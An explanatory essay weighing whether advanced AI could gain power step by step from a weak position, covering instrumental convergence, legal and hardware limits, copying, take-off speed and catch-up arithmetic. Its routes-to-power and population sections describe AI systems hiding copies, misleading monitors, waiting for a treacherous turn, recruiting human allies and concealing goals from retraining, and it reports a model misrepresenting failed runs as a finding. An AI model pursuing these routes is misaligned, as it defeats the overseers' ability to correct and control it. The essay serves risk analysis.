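# Whether advanced AI would gain power step by step from a weaker starting position

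## The two arguments and the terms needed to judge them

Researchers who study risks from artificial intelligence disagree about whether advanced AI would gain power step by step from a weaker starting position. Almost everyone accepts that AI systems own nothing, that they run on computers people control, and that people can switch them off. The dispute is about how much protection these facts offer. The reversal argument is that AI systems start without advantages over humans but could quickly gain them. The opposing early-weakness argument is that an AI would have to take its first steps toward power while it was still weak, so people would notice small gains and undo them, or the AI would expect this and not try.

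### What the words mean

In this debate, power means money, computing capacity, influence over people, control of infrastructure, and anything else that helps an agent pursue a wide range of goals. The definition comes from Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and later writers have mostly adopted it with little objection. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, complains that few versions of the case for AI risk discuss the concept of power at any length.

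A misaligned AI is one whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers and users intend. Even a small difference counts. Thorstad gives the example of a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Carlsmith imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid that, during certain storms, sends electricity to town A and none to town B. This could be very harmful, but the AI isn't seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or if it resisted when engineers tried to take away its control of the grid.

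Takeover means that AI systems actively seize enough power that humans can no longer control the course of events. Disempowerment is broader and covers any case in which humans lose control over their collective future, whether something seizes that control or it slips away gradually. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales gives an example of disempowerment without takeover, in which AI has made the world so complex that people can no longer understand it well enough to shape it.

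An incremental power gain is an increase in power through many small steps, none of which is decisive alone. For example, an AI might get access to one rented server, use it to earn enough to rent three more, and keep expanding in this way.

### Why an AI might want power

The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence* that an AI that wants only to prove theorems could still use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search for proofs. A rudimentary version of this behavior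 has already appeared in training, when OpenAI rewarded two teams of simulated agents only for success at hide-and-seek and they learned to take blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith presents the thesis as an empirical claim and restricts it to systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and have objectives that have gone wrong in some way. Training might produce a planner of this sort that never considers plans to seize power, though Carlsmith thinks that would be delicate to do. Thorstad objects that something can be useful for many goals without agents being likely to pursue it, let alone to a catastrophic degree.

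### The reversal argument

The plainest statement is Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky, who sets motive aside and asks only whether AI systems could defeat humanity if they tried. Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. The first AI systems that can do the intellectual work of a human will have no bodies, no property and no control over the computers they run on. (Empirical.)
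2. Whoever trains such a system will be able to run a very large number of copies of it straight away. (Empirical. It depends on how much more it costs to train a system than to run it.)
3. The copies can turn their work into money, more computing capacity and new technology, fast enough for their numbers and resources to rival those of humanity. (Empirical.)
4. People will not stop this growth while they still can. (Empirical.)
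5. A population with human-level skills, at least as many members as humanity and comparable resources could overpower humanity if it acted together. (Close to true by the definition of power, except that whether AI systems would act together is an empirical matter.)

Therefore AI systems could go from being weaker than humanity to being stronger, and could do so quickly.

None of this requires an AI smarter than a clever person. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, before the copies have earned any money. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects fewer but faster copies. He predicts millions, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical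 world may slow them down. The two estimates imply fairly similar amounts of work.

The weakest premise is probably that people would fail to stop the growth, since they might be able to unplug the servers if AI systems caused trouble. Cold Takes concedes that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but replies that a large population of them would probably find some way to protect itself, for instance by getting human allies to rent property and servers on its behalf. The post calls these scenarios speculative. Its conclusion is also only about what AI systems *could* do. A claim about what they would do requires a motive, which instrumental convergence is meant to supply.

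### The early-weakness argument

Sceptics have often made the opposite case in a sentence or two. In 2016 an interviewer put the extinction scenario to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" (By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious use.) Blake Richards and colleagues gave a fuller version in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argued that an AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres until the whole economy ran automatically, so it would have reason to keep them around.

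*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assembles remarks like these into what it calls the checkpoints for intervention argument. Before an AI could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. At each of these points they could intervene. The early-weakness argument has the same core but is narrower, since it concerns gradual accumulation only, and it adds a claim about what the AI itself would foresee:

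1. AI systems will be weaker than humans at the time when they must take their first steps toward power. (Empirical.)
2. From that position, the way to greater power leads through many small gains that people did not intend. (Empirical.)
3. People would notice enough of these gains, early enough, to stop the system and take back what it had gained, which Carlsmith calls correction. (Empirical.)
4. An AI capable of planning would expect correction, and would judge that it had more to lose than to win by trying. (Partly a matter of logic, since it is a comparison of expected gains and losses. The odds, and what the AI cares about, are empirical.)

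Therefore a step-by-step accumulation of power by AI systems is unlikely.

The argument does not require every AI to be prudent, because people stop reckless systems that try to gain power, and careful systems hold back. It applies less well to a system that can tell which small gains would go unnoticed.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* rejects most of the checkpoints, arguing that a superintelligence would get past them. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, persuade people, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. Even if true, this doesn't answer the early-weakness argument, because a system that can do these things is no longer weak. The paper's other reply is stronger. People can only use a checkpoint if they recognise it and agree to act on it. The precedent isn't encouraging, since no leading laboratory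 paused when the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems.

The two arguments share their first premise and contradict each other only on whether people would stop an AI's growth in time. Someone could consistently accept most of both, believing that AI systems will never manage to accumulate power gradually in secret but will still end up with more power than humans have.

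### Power to do things and power over people

Bales shows that more power for AI need not mean less for humans, because "power" can mean two things. Power-to is the capacity to do things, and power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. When one party holds illegitimate power over another, the second party has necessarily lost something. The same is not true of legitimate power. A basketball coach has power over the players, but we would not say that the coach disempowers them if they consent to it and benefit from it. One party can also gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can everyone the cure keeps alive.

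Instrumental convergence and Carlsmith's definition of power both concern power-to. The quick inference from "AI will gain power" to "humans will lose it" therefore uses "power" in two different senses. Bales thinks the inference can be repaired in two ways. An AI might use its capacities to get power over people, either to direct their labour or to keep them from shutting it down. Or it might acquire limited resources, such as land or minerals, and leave people with less.

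How much people would lose depends heavily on how far the AI's goals reach. A trading system whose goal is to give good advice on one trade within the next minute has little use for the world's resources, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, has a use for all of them. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such unlimited goals. The kind of loss could also vary. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth and live well on it, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy in which humans have no say. Whether that counts as disempowerment depends partly on one's values.

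An AI has a reason to control people only while they are useful or dangerous to it, and it can control them only once it is strong enough. Bales calls the range of AI strength where both conditions hold a Goldilocks zone, and leaves open whether it exists. People are most dangerous to an AI that is still too weak to be in that zone, so its motive to reduce the threat is strongest when it is least able to do so.

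The distinction also changes what we should expect from correction. When a company gives an AI a budget and the AI makes a profit with it, both gain power-to, so no one will rush to undo those gains.

### Four routes from weakness to power

Bales and colleagues classify the paths to AI power by whether AI succeeds through superior capability, sheer numbers, or people giving power away. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four scenarios in which AI systems gain a decisive advantage, and stresses that they are not mutually exclusive. Classifying the paths by what people would see while power was changing hands is more useful for judging the early-weakness argument, and it gives four routes.

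The early-weakness argument concerns the small, covert gains an AI could make. It might gradually take computing capacity without permission, open accounts, hide copies of itself and mislead the people who monitor it.

An advanced AI could also wait and then seize power suddenly. Cold Takes describes a scenario in which AI systems mostly behave well while people deploy more and more of them. The systems resemble a discontented population that avoids isolated, doomed revolts until it sees a chance to rise together. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a cooperative AI stops cooperating.

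An AI could also gain power lawfully, through work and trade. An AI that uses force risks retaliation, including from any AI systems still on the human side, and Bales suggests it might do better to pay people for what it wants. Its wealth and influence would then grow openly.

Finally, people could hand power over voluntarily because they benefit from doing so. Bales and colleagues mention that armed forces might let AI control their drones. Sotala describes an economic mechanism in which, as machines take over more tasks, the jobs that require flexibility become the remaining bottlenecks. This strengthens the incentive to develop more general AI and put it in charge of those jobs. People could hand over power in these ways without the AI scheming for it or even wanting it. Researchers who study the slow version call it gradual disempowerment.

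If the early-weakness argument is sound, covert small gains are unlikely. The argument does not apply to the other three routes, because none of them requires small gains that people did not intend. An AI that waits does nothing for people to notice, and if small attempts reliably fail, it has a reason to wait until a single attempt could succeed. When an AI gains power lawfully, people see the growth and many profit from it. In a handover, people give the AI power themselves, so there is no unintended gain for them to correct.

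Weakness still matters on those routes. Developers may retrain or replace a waiting AI before it gets a chance to act, a weak trading partner gets poor terms, and people can reverse an early handover more easily than a late one. But each of these considerations needs its own evidence. The routes also combine. Sotala notes that an AI that had gradually gained a great deal of power could later act decisively. In the Cold Takes scenario, people do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful while the systems wait, and the systems make secret acquisitions only near the end. By then the systems would not be weak, so an argument from weakness could no longer count against those steps.

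### The judgements to make, in order

Anyone who wants to decide between the two arguments has to settle the following:

1. What do AI systems lack at the start, and what do they already have? Both arguments assume an answer, and a system that already writes software or manages money for its users does not start from nothing.
2. How fast could the disadvantage disappear? The less time it takes, the fewer chances people have to react.
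3. Would people detect small gains, and could they then reverse them?
4. What would a weak AI choose to do: act at once, wait, or cooperate?
5. Would trade and law still restrain AI systems once those systems no longer needed what humans had to offer?
6. How much power will people hand over without any AI having to take it?
7. When human groups have risen from weakness to dominance, how did they do it, and how far does the comparison carry over to AI?
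8. What have AI systems actually done so far from their weak position?

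## What AI systems lack and what they already have

Both arguments start from the claim that AI systems are weak, which is still mostly true in late 2026. Some of these weaknesses come from limited ability and others from the law. A more capable AI may succeed at jobs that current systems aren't good enough to do, but it still couldn't legally own a house, though it might find a person to own one on its behalf.

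### Law and property

No US state treats an AI system as a legal person, so an AI can't own property or sign a contract in its own name. Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws against AI personhood (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), and Tennessee did the same in April 2026. Tennessee's law excludes algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person", according to a summary by the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill in March by 94 votes to 2. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, argued that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). Most of Oklahoma's AI bills then stalled (Eger, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump’s order*, 2026). A Kentucky legislator announced another such bill in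 September.

Other laws make people the owners of what an AI produces and hold them responsible for the harm it causes. In Arkansas, the person who gives a generative AI its instructions owns the result, according to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from defending themselves in a lawsuit by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

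Only legislators and courts can remove this weakness, however capable AI becomes, and none of the state laws has an expiry date that would make legislators reconsider. But a capable AI might get around it by running a company. A company is a legal person, so the AI could use its money without owning any of it. A pending Ohio bill would close that gap by barring AI from serving as an officer, director or manager, BeInCrypto reports.

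These laws also matter much less to an AI that gains power covertly, since it doesn't need legal title to what it steals. They mainly obstruct gaining power lawfully through work and trade.

### Bodies

AI systems have no bodies of their own, but they are getting better at controlling robots. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The previous version scored 27.6%. Fable 5.2 also beat most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots.

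That was a simulation. To act in the physical world, AI systems still need both the skill to move a robot and somebody to build the robots and connect the model to them. Greater capability supplies the skill, but humans decide whether to provide the robots, unless the AI has money to spend or can persuade people to do the physical work themselves.

### Chips, electricity and the off switch

A model is a very large file that does nothing until it runs on specialised chips. People make the chips, generate the electricity and replace the parts that fail, so they can withhold what the model needs to run. The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The governments of these two countries could in principle reach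 most of it.

A more capable AI might get more work out of each chip, but it would still need chips. It would need factories, power stations and machines to run them to do without human suppliers. Being more capable could help it design all of these, but they could be built only if people allowed it or failed to stop it.

People can switch off an AI, at least when it does nothing to resist. According to the blogger thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government forced Anthropic, a leading AI company, to withdraw its best public model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, three days after its release. The government acted because of a jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards. The case is weaker evidence of how people would deal with a misbehaving AI, because here they knew what the problem was and had only one company to contact.

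That second condition holds for most of the strongest models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists that month's eight main releases, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Nobody outside those companies can download any of them. Customers send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud partner runs, and the developer decides when to retire the model.

Open-weight models are different because their developers publish the files for anyone to run. Once thousands of people have a copy, no single owner can switch the model off or retrain every copy. The developer's decision to publish removes that weakness and can't be reversed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If that lag holds, a level of hacking skill that one company can withdraw today will be available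 to anyone with the hardware by next summer.

The owner of a closed model has the legal right and physical ability to retrain it at will, however intelligent the model is. But the owner has to know that something is wrong in order to correct it. A more capable AI might be better at hiding a goal that its developers would want to train away, so greater capability could make retraining less useful.

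### Gaps in skill

The last weakness is the one that greater capability removes by definition. The question is how much of it is left.

The research group Epoch AI has tested this on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The researchers count 65% as a failure because they would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a human had submitted it.

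OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In general, the models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement.

In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, against 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's average rose 17 points from one version to the next. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

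The best model scores lower, at just 12%, on a harder benchmark in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which covers chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and eight other fields. An AI trying to get rich or secure its own hardware would want skills like these. But the benchmark was designed to challenge the best models, so the low score partly reflects the choice of problems.

The gap in judgement probably matters more to the early-weakness argument than any average measure of ability. Gaining power in secret is open-ended work with no set criteria for success, and an AI that mistakes its own error for a discovery would be likely to slip up, though it would be unwise to count on this weakness lasting long.

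### Access is not ownership

But AI systems already have much that a newcomer to power would normally lack. More than a billion people use them. Companies give them access to working systems, and OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra can update customer records, organise a calendar, draft text in a user's email and install software. AI systems also write most of the code at some of the laboratories that build them. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. Some of that code presumably helps to train and monitor later models.

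AI systems don't own these things, though people often make the mistake of adding them up as if they did. A bank clerk who handles millions every week doesn't own the money, and the bank can take away the clerk's keys. Similarly, an AI with a company's passwords has access only as long as the company wants it to, although people keep permitting more because it is useful.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing, describes how the blogger asked the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the owner's time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sales representatives which park and water projects were coming up. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The model did nearly all the work of a small company, but any money the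 newsletter makes will belong to the blogger.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that people gain power over time largely because they are paid for their work. AI systems don't need wages to do what their developers trained them to do, so Grace thinks their earnings will probably go to their owners in most cases. In that case, she argues, there is less reason to expect AI systems to accumulate power in steps, and they start at a severe disadvantage to humans.

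Grace allows that an AI writing advertisements might word them to slightly further its own goals as well, so access can matter even without ownership. A bank clerk isn't rich but is the person best placed to steal from the bank, and an AI that reads a company's email and writes its software is in a similar position. The inventory should therefore list access as an opportunity to gain power that others may fail to notice, not as power the AI can already keep.

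### One person and humanity

Grace thinks a common argument about AI gets the source of human power wrong. The argument is that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so an AI more intelligent than a human would dominate humans. For example, Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the world. Bob isn't cleverer, but he inherits the discoveries of everyone who lived between them, and banks, trade and instant messaging help him coordinate with millions of strangers.

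Human-level intelligence alone therefore gives an AI very little power. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace argues that an AI twice as clever as any person could buy a larger share of the technology everyone else uses, if society let it buy things, but wouldn't have technology twice as good. Exceptions include tasks that only a handful of people can do at all, such as the hardest mathematics, where an AI slightly better than the best of them would be ahead of everybody.

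Even within one society, intelligence is only one advantage among several. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but not enough to make anyone a ruler. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help, and AI systems may have little of any of them. Grace adds that AI systems should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools. An AI that made pictures would have been far faster than an illustrator in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using an image generator in late 2022.

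Of these, trust is the scarcest for AI. Employers don't know what an AI system's values are, and even a well-meaning system is a risk to use if nobody can check them. The worry still seems current with GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* criticizes for struggling to work out what the user wanted, even though it solves extremely hard problems. The post also reports that most users' reactions have been negative. People have to decide to trust an AI, and greater capability alone won't settle the matter, because an AI could become better at seeming trustworthy without being any more so. But distrust seems to limit AI's use less than one might have hoped in 2022, given how much of its own code Anthropic now has Claude write.

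The part of Grace's argument about shared knowledge has also weakened, as she half expected. In 2022 she guessed that AI systems would probably beat humans at absorbing what humanity has written down and at coordinating with one another. Hindustan Times describes an Anthropic experiment in which Fable 5.2 began with an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (copies working on parts of the job) for eight days, and produced a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop. That is closer to the work of a company than of one person, but still far from the work of a civilisation, and the model could learn from the many operating systems that people had already written.

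### A population without bodies

Karnofsky's case for worry compares populations, so it largely avoids the mistake of comparing one AI with one person. He asks the reader to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He argues that we would worry about them, so we should also worry about a comparable number of AIs without bodies.

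AI systems could earn money by trading or research, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and recruit people through payment, deception or threats. They might not even need to leave the company that runs them. Karnofsky suggests that they could pretend to do the company's work while using its servers for their own ends.

The comparison with people on another planet is a good answer to the objection that AI systems have no bodies, but a weaker one to objections about the other things they lack. Lacking bodies matters much less than lacking hardware that nobody else controls. The people on the other planet own their computers and power stations, and nobody here can switch them off or alter their goals, whereas a population of AIs would be running in its opponents' data centres. Karnofsky sees this difficulty, which is why his scenarios have human allies renting servers for the AIs.

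Grace doesn't deny that enough AIs together could outmatch humanity. On her account, the outcome depends on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it goes towards taking power. The world's AIs shouldn't be counted as one party facing humanity, because they may be working on unrelated things. Grace describes a plausible world in which some AI systems trade shares, others make films, some try to win elections for the Democrats and others try to make Walmart more profitable. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AIs wouldn't help if their goals differed from ours and they were willing to cooperate against us. That is true, but both conditions need evidence. Fable's subagents show that copies of one model can work together on a task somebody has set them, but not that Fable would side with a rival company's model against the people running both.

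Humans don't act as a single party either. The US government could take Fable 5 away from its users because Anthropic was an American company and had the only copies, but it couldn't take away a model that a foreign laboratory had published and thousands of people had already downloaded.

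## How fast the disadvantage could disappear

The weaknesses of AI systems protect people only while those weaknesses last. If an AI needed thirty years to catch up, its opponents would have time to notice and respond, but if it needed only one, it might catch up before a parliament could pass a law in response. Several mechanisms could close the gap, and they differ a lot in speed and in how much evidence supports them.

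### Copying

Raising and training one human expert takes decades, whereas a developer that has trained a leading AI model can run a great many copies of it on the same hardware, because training costs far more than running the model. Karnofsky used this difference in cost to estimate in 2022 that the hardware could run several hundred million copies for a year each. He took the costs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036. The copies would form a workforce more than 1,000 times the size of Google's and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces.

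Estimates based on real chips now exist. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimated that a company like OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, counting only tasks that AI could already do. The 90% range ran from 400,000 to around 300 million.

A year later Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a similar estimate for the whole world. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits how many AI chips factories can make, to estimate the number of chips made from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied it by the number of agents each chip could run. This gave tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, these would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about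 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These totals are similar to Karnofsky's, but Karnofsky counted the copies one developer could run on the hardware from one training run, whereas Li and Bye count chips that will belong to many rival companies. Karnofsky also assumed that each copy could do anything a person can do from a computer. The numbers in the reversal argument are close to being reached, but today's agents don't yet have that level of skill.

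The number of copies also rises without new chips, because models get cheaper to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) for GPT-3.5 in late 2022. Less than three years later, a model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04 per million tokens, 500 times less.

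### Running speed

A developer can use computing power to run more copies of an AI, or fewer copies that think for longer or work faster. Speed matters to the dispute because people don't speed up along with the machines.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought he and his colleagues would have chosen a different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. Equivalently, the century could last its usual length while everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

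A fast AI would gain most in work that happens entirely on computers, such as programming, hacking and trading. It couldn't speed up everything, because drug trials in humans have to wait for patients' bodies to respond and power stations take years to build.

### Shared knowledge

When a developer teaches a model a new skill, every copy made from then on has it, whereas people have to train each apprentice separately and most of what an expert knows is lost when they die. Carlsmith lists coordination among the advantages a misaligned AI might have, since copies of one system may be able to share information much better than human groups do. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a single system could be an expert in many fields and apply ideas from one to another. It could also get the equivalent of a million years' training in a branch of mathematics that is only five years old.

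The advantage is smaller while the copies are at work. One copy's discoveries reach the others only if it shares them or the developer trains the next version on them. Copies also have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them checking one another's work might all miss the same error.

### AI doing AI research

AI systems that can improve AI might set off what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a software feedback loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms and those algorithms produce better AI, without needing more chips.

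Most inventions that help researchers don't start a self-sustaining loop of progress. The Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, presumably saved Xerox's engineers some time when they designed its successor, but the effect faded almost at once. For a loop to sustain itself, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance, many times in a row. If the first automated researchers double the performance of the next generation, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, progress dies out. Estimates from several areas of software suggest that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled performance. On that basis, MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that the loop would accelerate progress.

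In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and people supervised the work, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude did a quarter of the research alone. The rise over six months is more striking than the level. Even if that 26% took no time and people did everything else at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

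MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. They estimate that it grows at least 25-fold a year, because models become about 10 times cheaper to run each year and the hardware available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year. They say AI effort grows 600 times faster, comparing annual growth of 2,400% with 4%.

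That ratio can be misleading, since anything that starts from almost nothing can grow by thousands of percent and still matter little. It becomes important once AI research effort has caught up with human research effort, because the total would then grow at the AI's rate. The 25-fold figure also assumes that current trends last until then. In a conservative scenario, where a shortage of electricity has stopped training runs from getting larger and there is no feedback loop, MacAskill and Moorhouse project that AI research effort would grow fivefold a year in the decade after it catches up.

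### New technology

More copies and better software make an AI stronger inside the data centre, but to do without human suppliers it would also need new technology and a way to build it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect automated research to produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. In their simplest model, that requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, and even their conservative scenario has it growing ten-million-fold. They think industrial growth would also speed up once robots could build more robots. A $100,000 robot working almost around the clock could put in about five times the hours of a worker paid $50,000 a year, so its work would be worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for upkeep, the robot would pay for itself in less than six months. If the owner spent all the earnings on more robots, their number would double in that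 time.

The calculation assumes robots that can already do a worker's job and factories that can build them. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that people can copy software almost instantly, while each robot has to be built in a factory that needs parts and workers. Even if robots became skilled overnight, production would take time to catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a fairly gradual start, since people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots. So robot production is probably the slowest mechanism to get going, and it's the one an AI would need to stop depending on people.

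### Fast, discontinuous and concentrated take-off

Researchers call the move from fairly advanced AI to much more capable and dangerous AI "take-off". They often argue about whether it will be fast or slow, but Carlsmith separates several questions that this way of putting it runs together:

- A *fast* take-off takes little time.
- A *discontinuous* take-off goes much faster than past trends would have led people to predict.
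- A *concentrated* take-off leaves one actor, which could be a misaligned AI, with far more powerful AI than anyone else has.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which feedback loops make AI capabilities grow explosively. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which one system keeps improving itself, using each improvement to make the next. Carlsmith thinks both would affect the danger, but serious risks could arise without either.

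Take-off can easily be fast without being discontinuous. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that has no sudden jumps. It still predicts only about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Even a "slow" take-off may not be slow in the ordinary sense. The researcher Paul Christiano defines it as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and a four-year doubling would already be much faster than any before it.

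A fast take-off gives people less time to correct a misaligned AI, and a discontinuous one gives them less warning. A concentrated take-off may be worse than either, because it leaves people without AI systems that could match the misaligned one. If many companies take off together, even very quickly, a misaligned AI at one of them faces opponents who are also getting stronger.

### Decisive strategic advantage

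Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take over the world. The holder may never use it, out of caution or decency, or may try and fail.

A sudden jump in capability could create such a lead. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued that gradual progress could too, and put the chance at 30% or more. In the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could probably have defeated them. If AI transforms the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. Technology companies often have leads that long, and a company can guard its secrets better than a country can. So a company, or an AI inside it, might keep its lead for the few years that matter.

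About a year and a half later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that a company could easily keep its lead. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company's rivals discover 100 useful ideas a year and the company has 300 that it keeps to itself, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone then works ten times faster, the rivals find 1,000 ideas a year and could make up those 300 in less than four months. The lead needed for world domination also shrinks, from 30 years to three, but that is 3,000 ideas in both cases, so the speed-up doesn't bring the company any closer to it.

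The company's secret ideas help it find new ones, but if 90% of its progress comes from discoveries that everybody can use, its rivals speed up almost as much. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a take-off would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the 20th century.

Kokotajlo still thinks a single company could probably gain power if it did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a take-off lasting several years. It could take control of the US government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, without having to win a war against it. He usually imagines that AI systems would already have taken over the company.

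By Kokotajlo's original estimate, a six-month lead would be decisive only if progress were 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution and the leader kept the full six months while everyone accelerated.

### How long it would take to catch up

Suppose a misaligned AI controls one ten-thousandth of the capacity of everyone who would oppose it. If its opponents can run 100 million agents, it can run 10,000. To match them, it has to double that ratio about 13.3 times, since 2^13.3 is roughly 10,000. How long this takes depends on how fast the ratio grows.

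Two recent measurements indicate how fast the AI industry is growing. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock of chips may grow at a different rate. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total capacity to run AI agents, across all chips sold so far, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

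The table shows how long an AI would take to catch up with its opponents if the *ratio* of its capacity to theirs grew at those rates or doubled every month.

| Starting ratio | Doubles every nine months | Grows 4.6-fold a year | Doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 5 years | 3 years | 7 months |
| 1 to 10,000 | 10 years | 6 years | 13 months |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 15 years | 9 years | 20 months |

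Starting a hundred times weaker would delay an AI by only five years if its relative power doubled every nine months, and by less than seven months if it doubled monthly. The AI would need the same number of doublings in both cases, but people would have nine months to react to each one in the first case and one month in the second.

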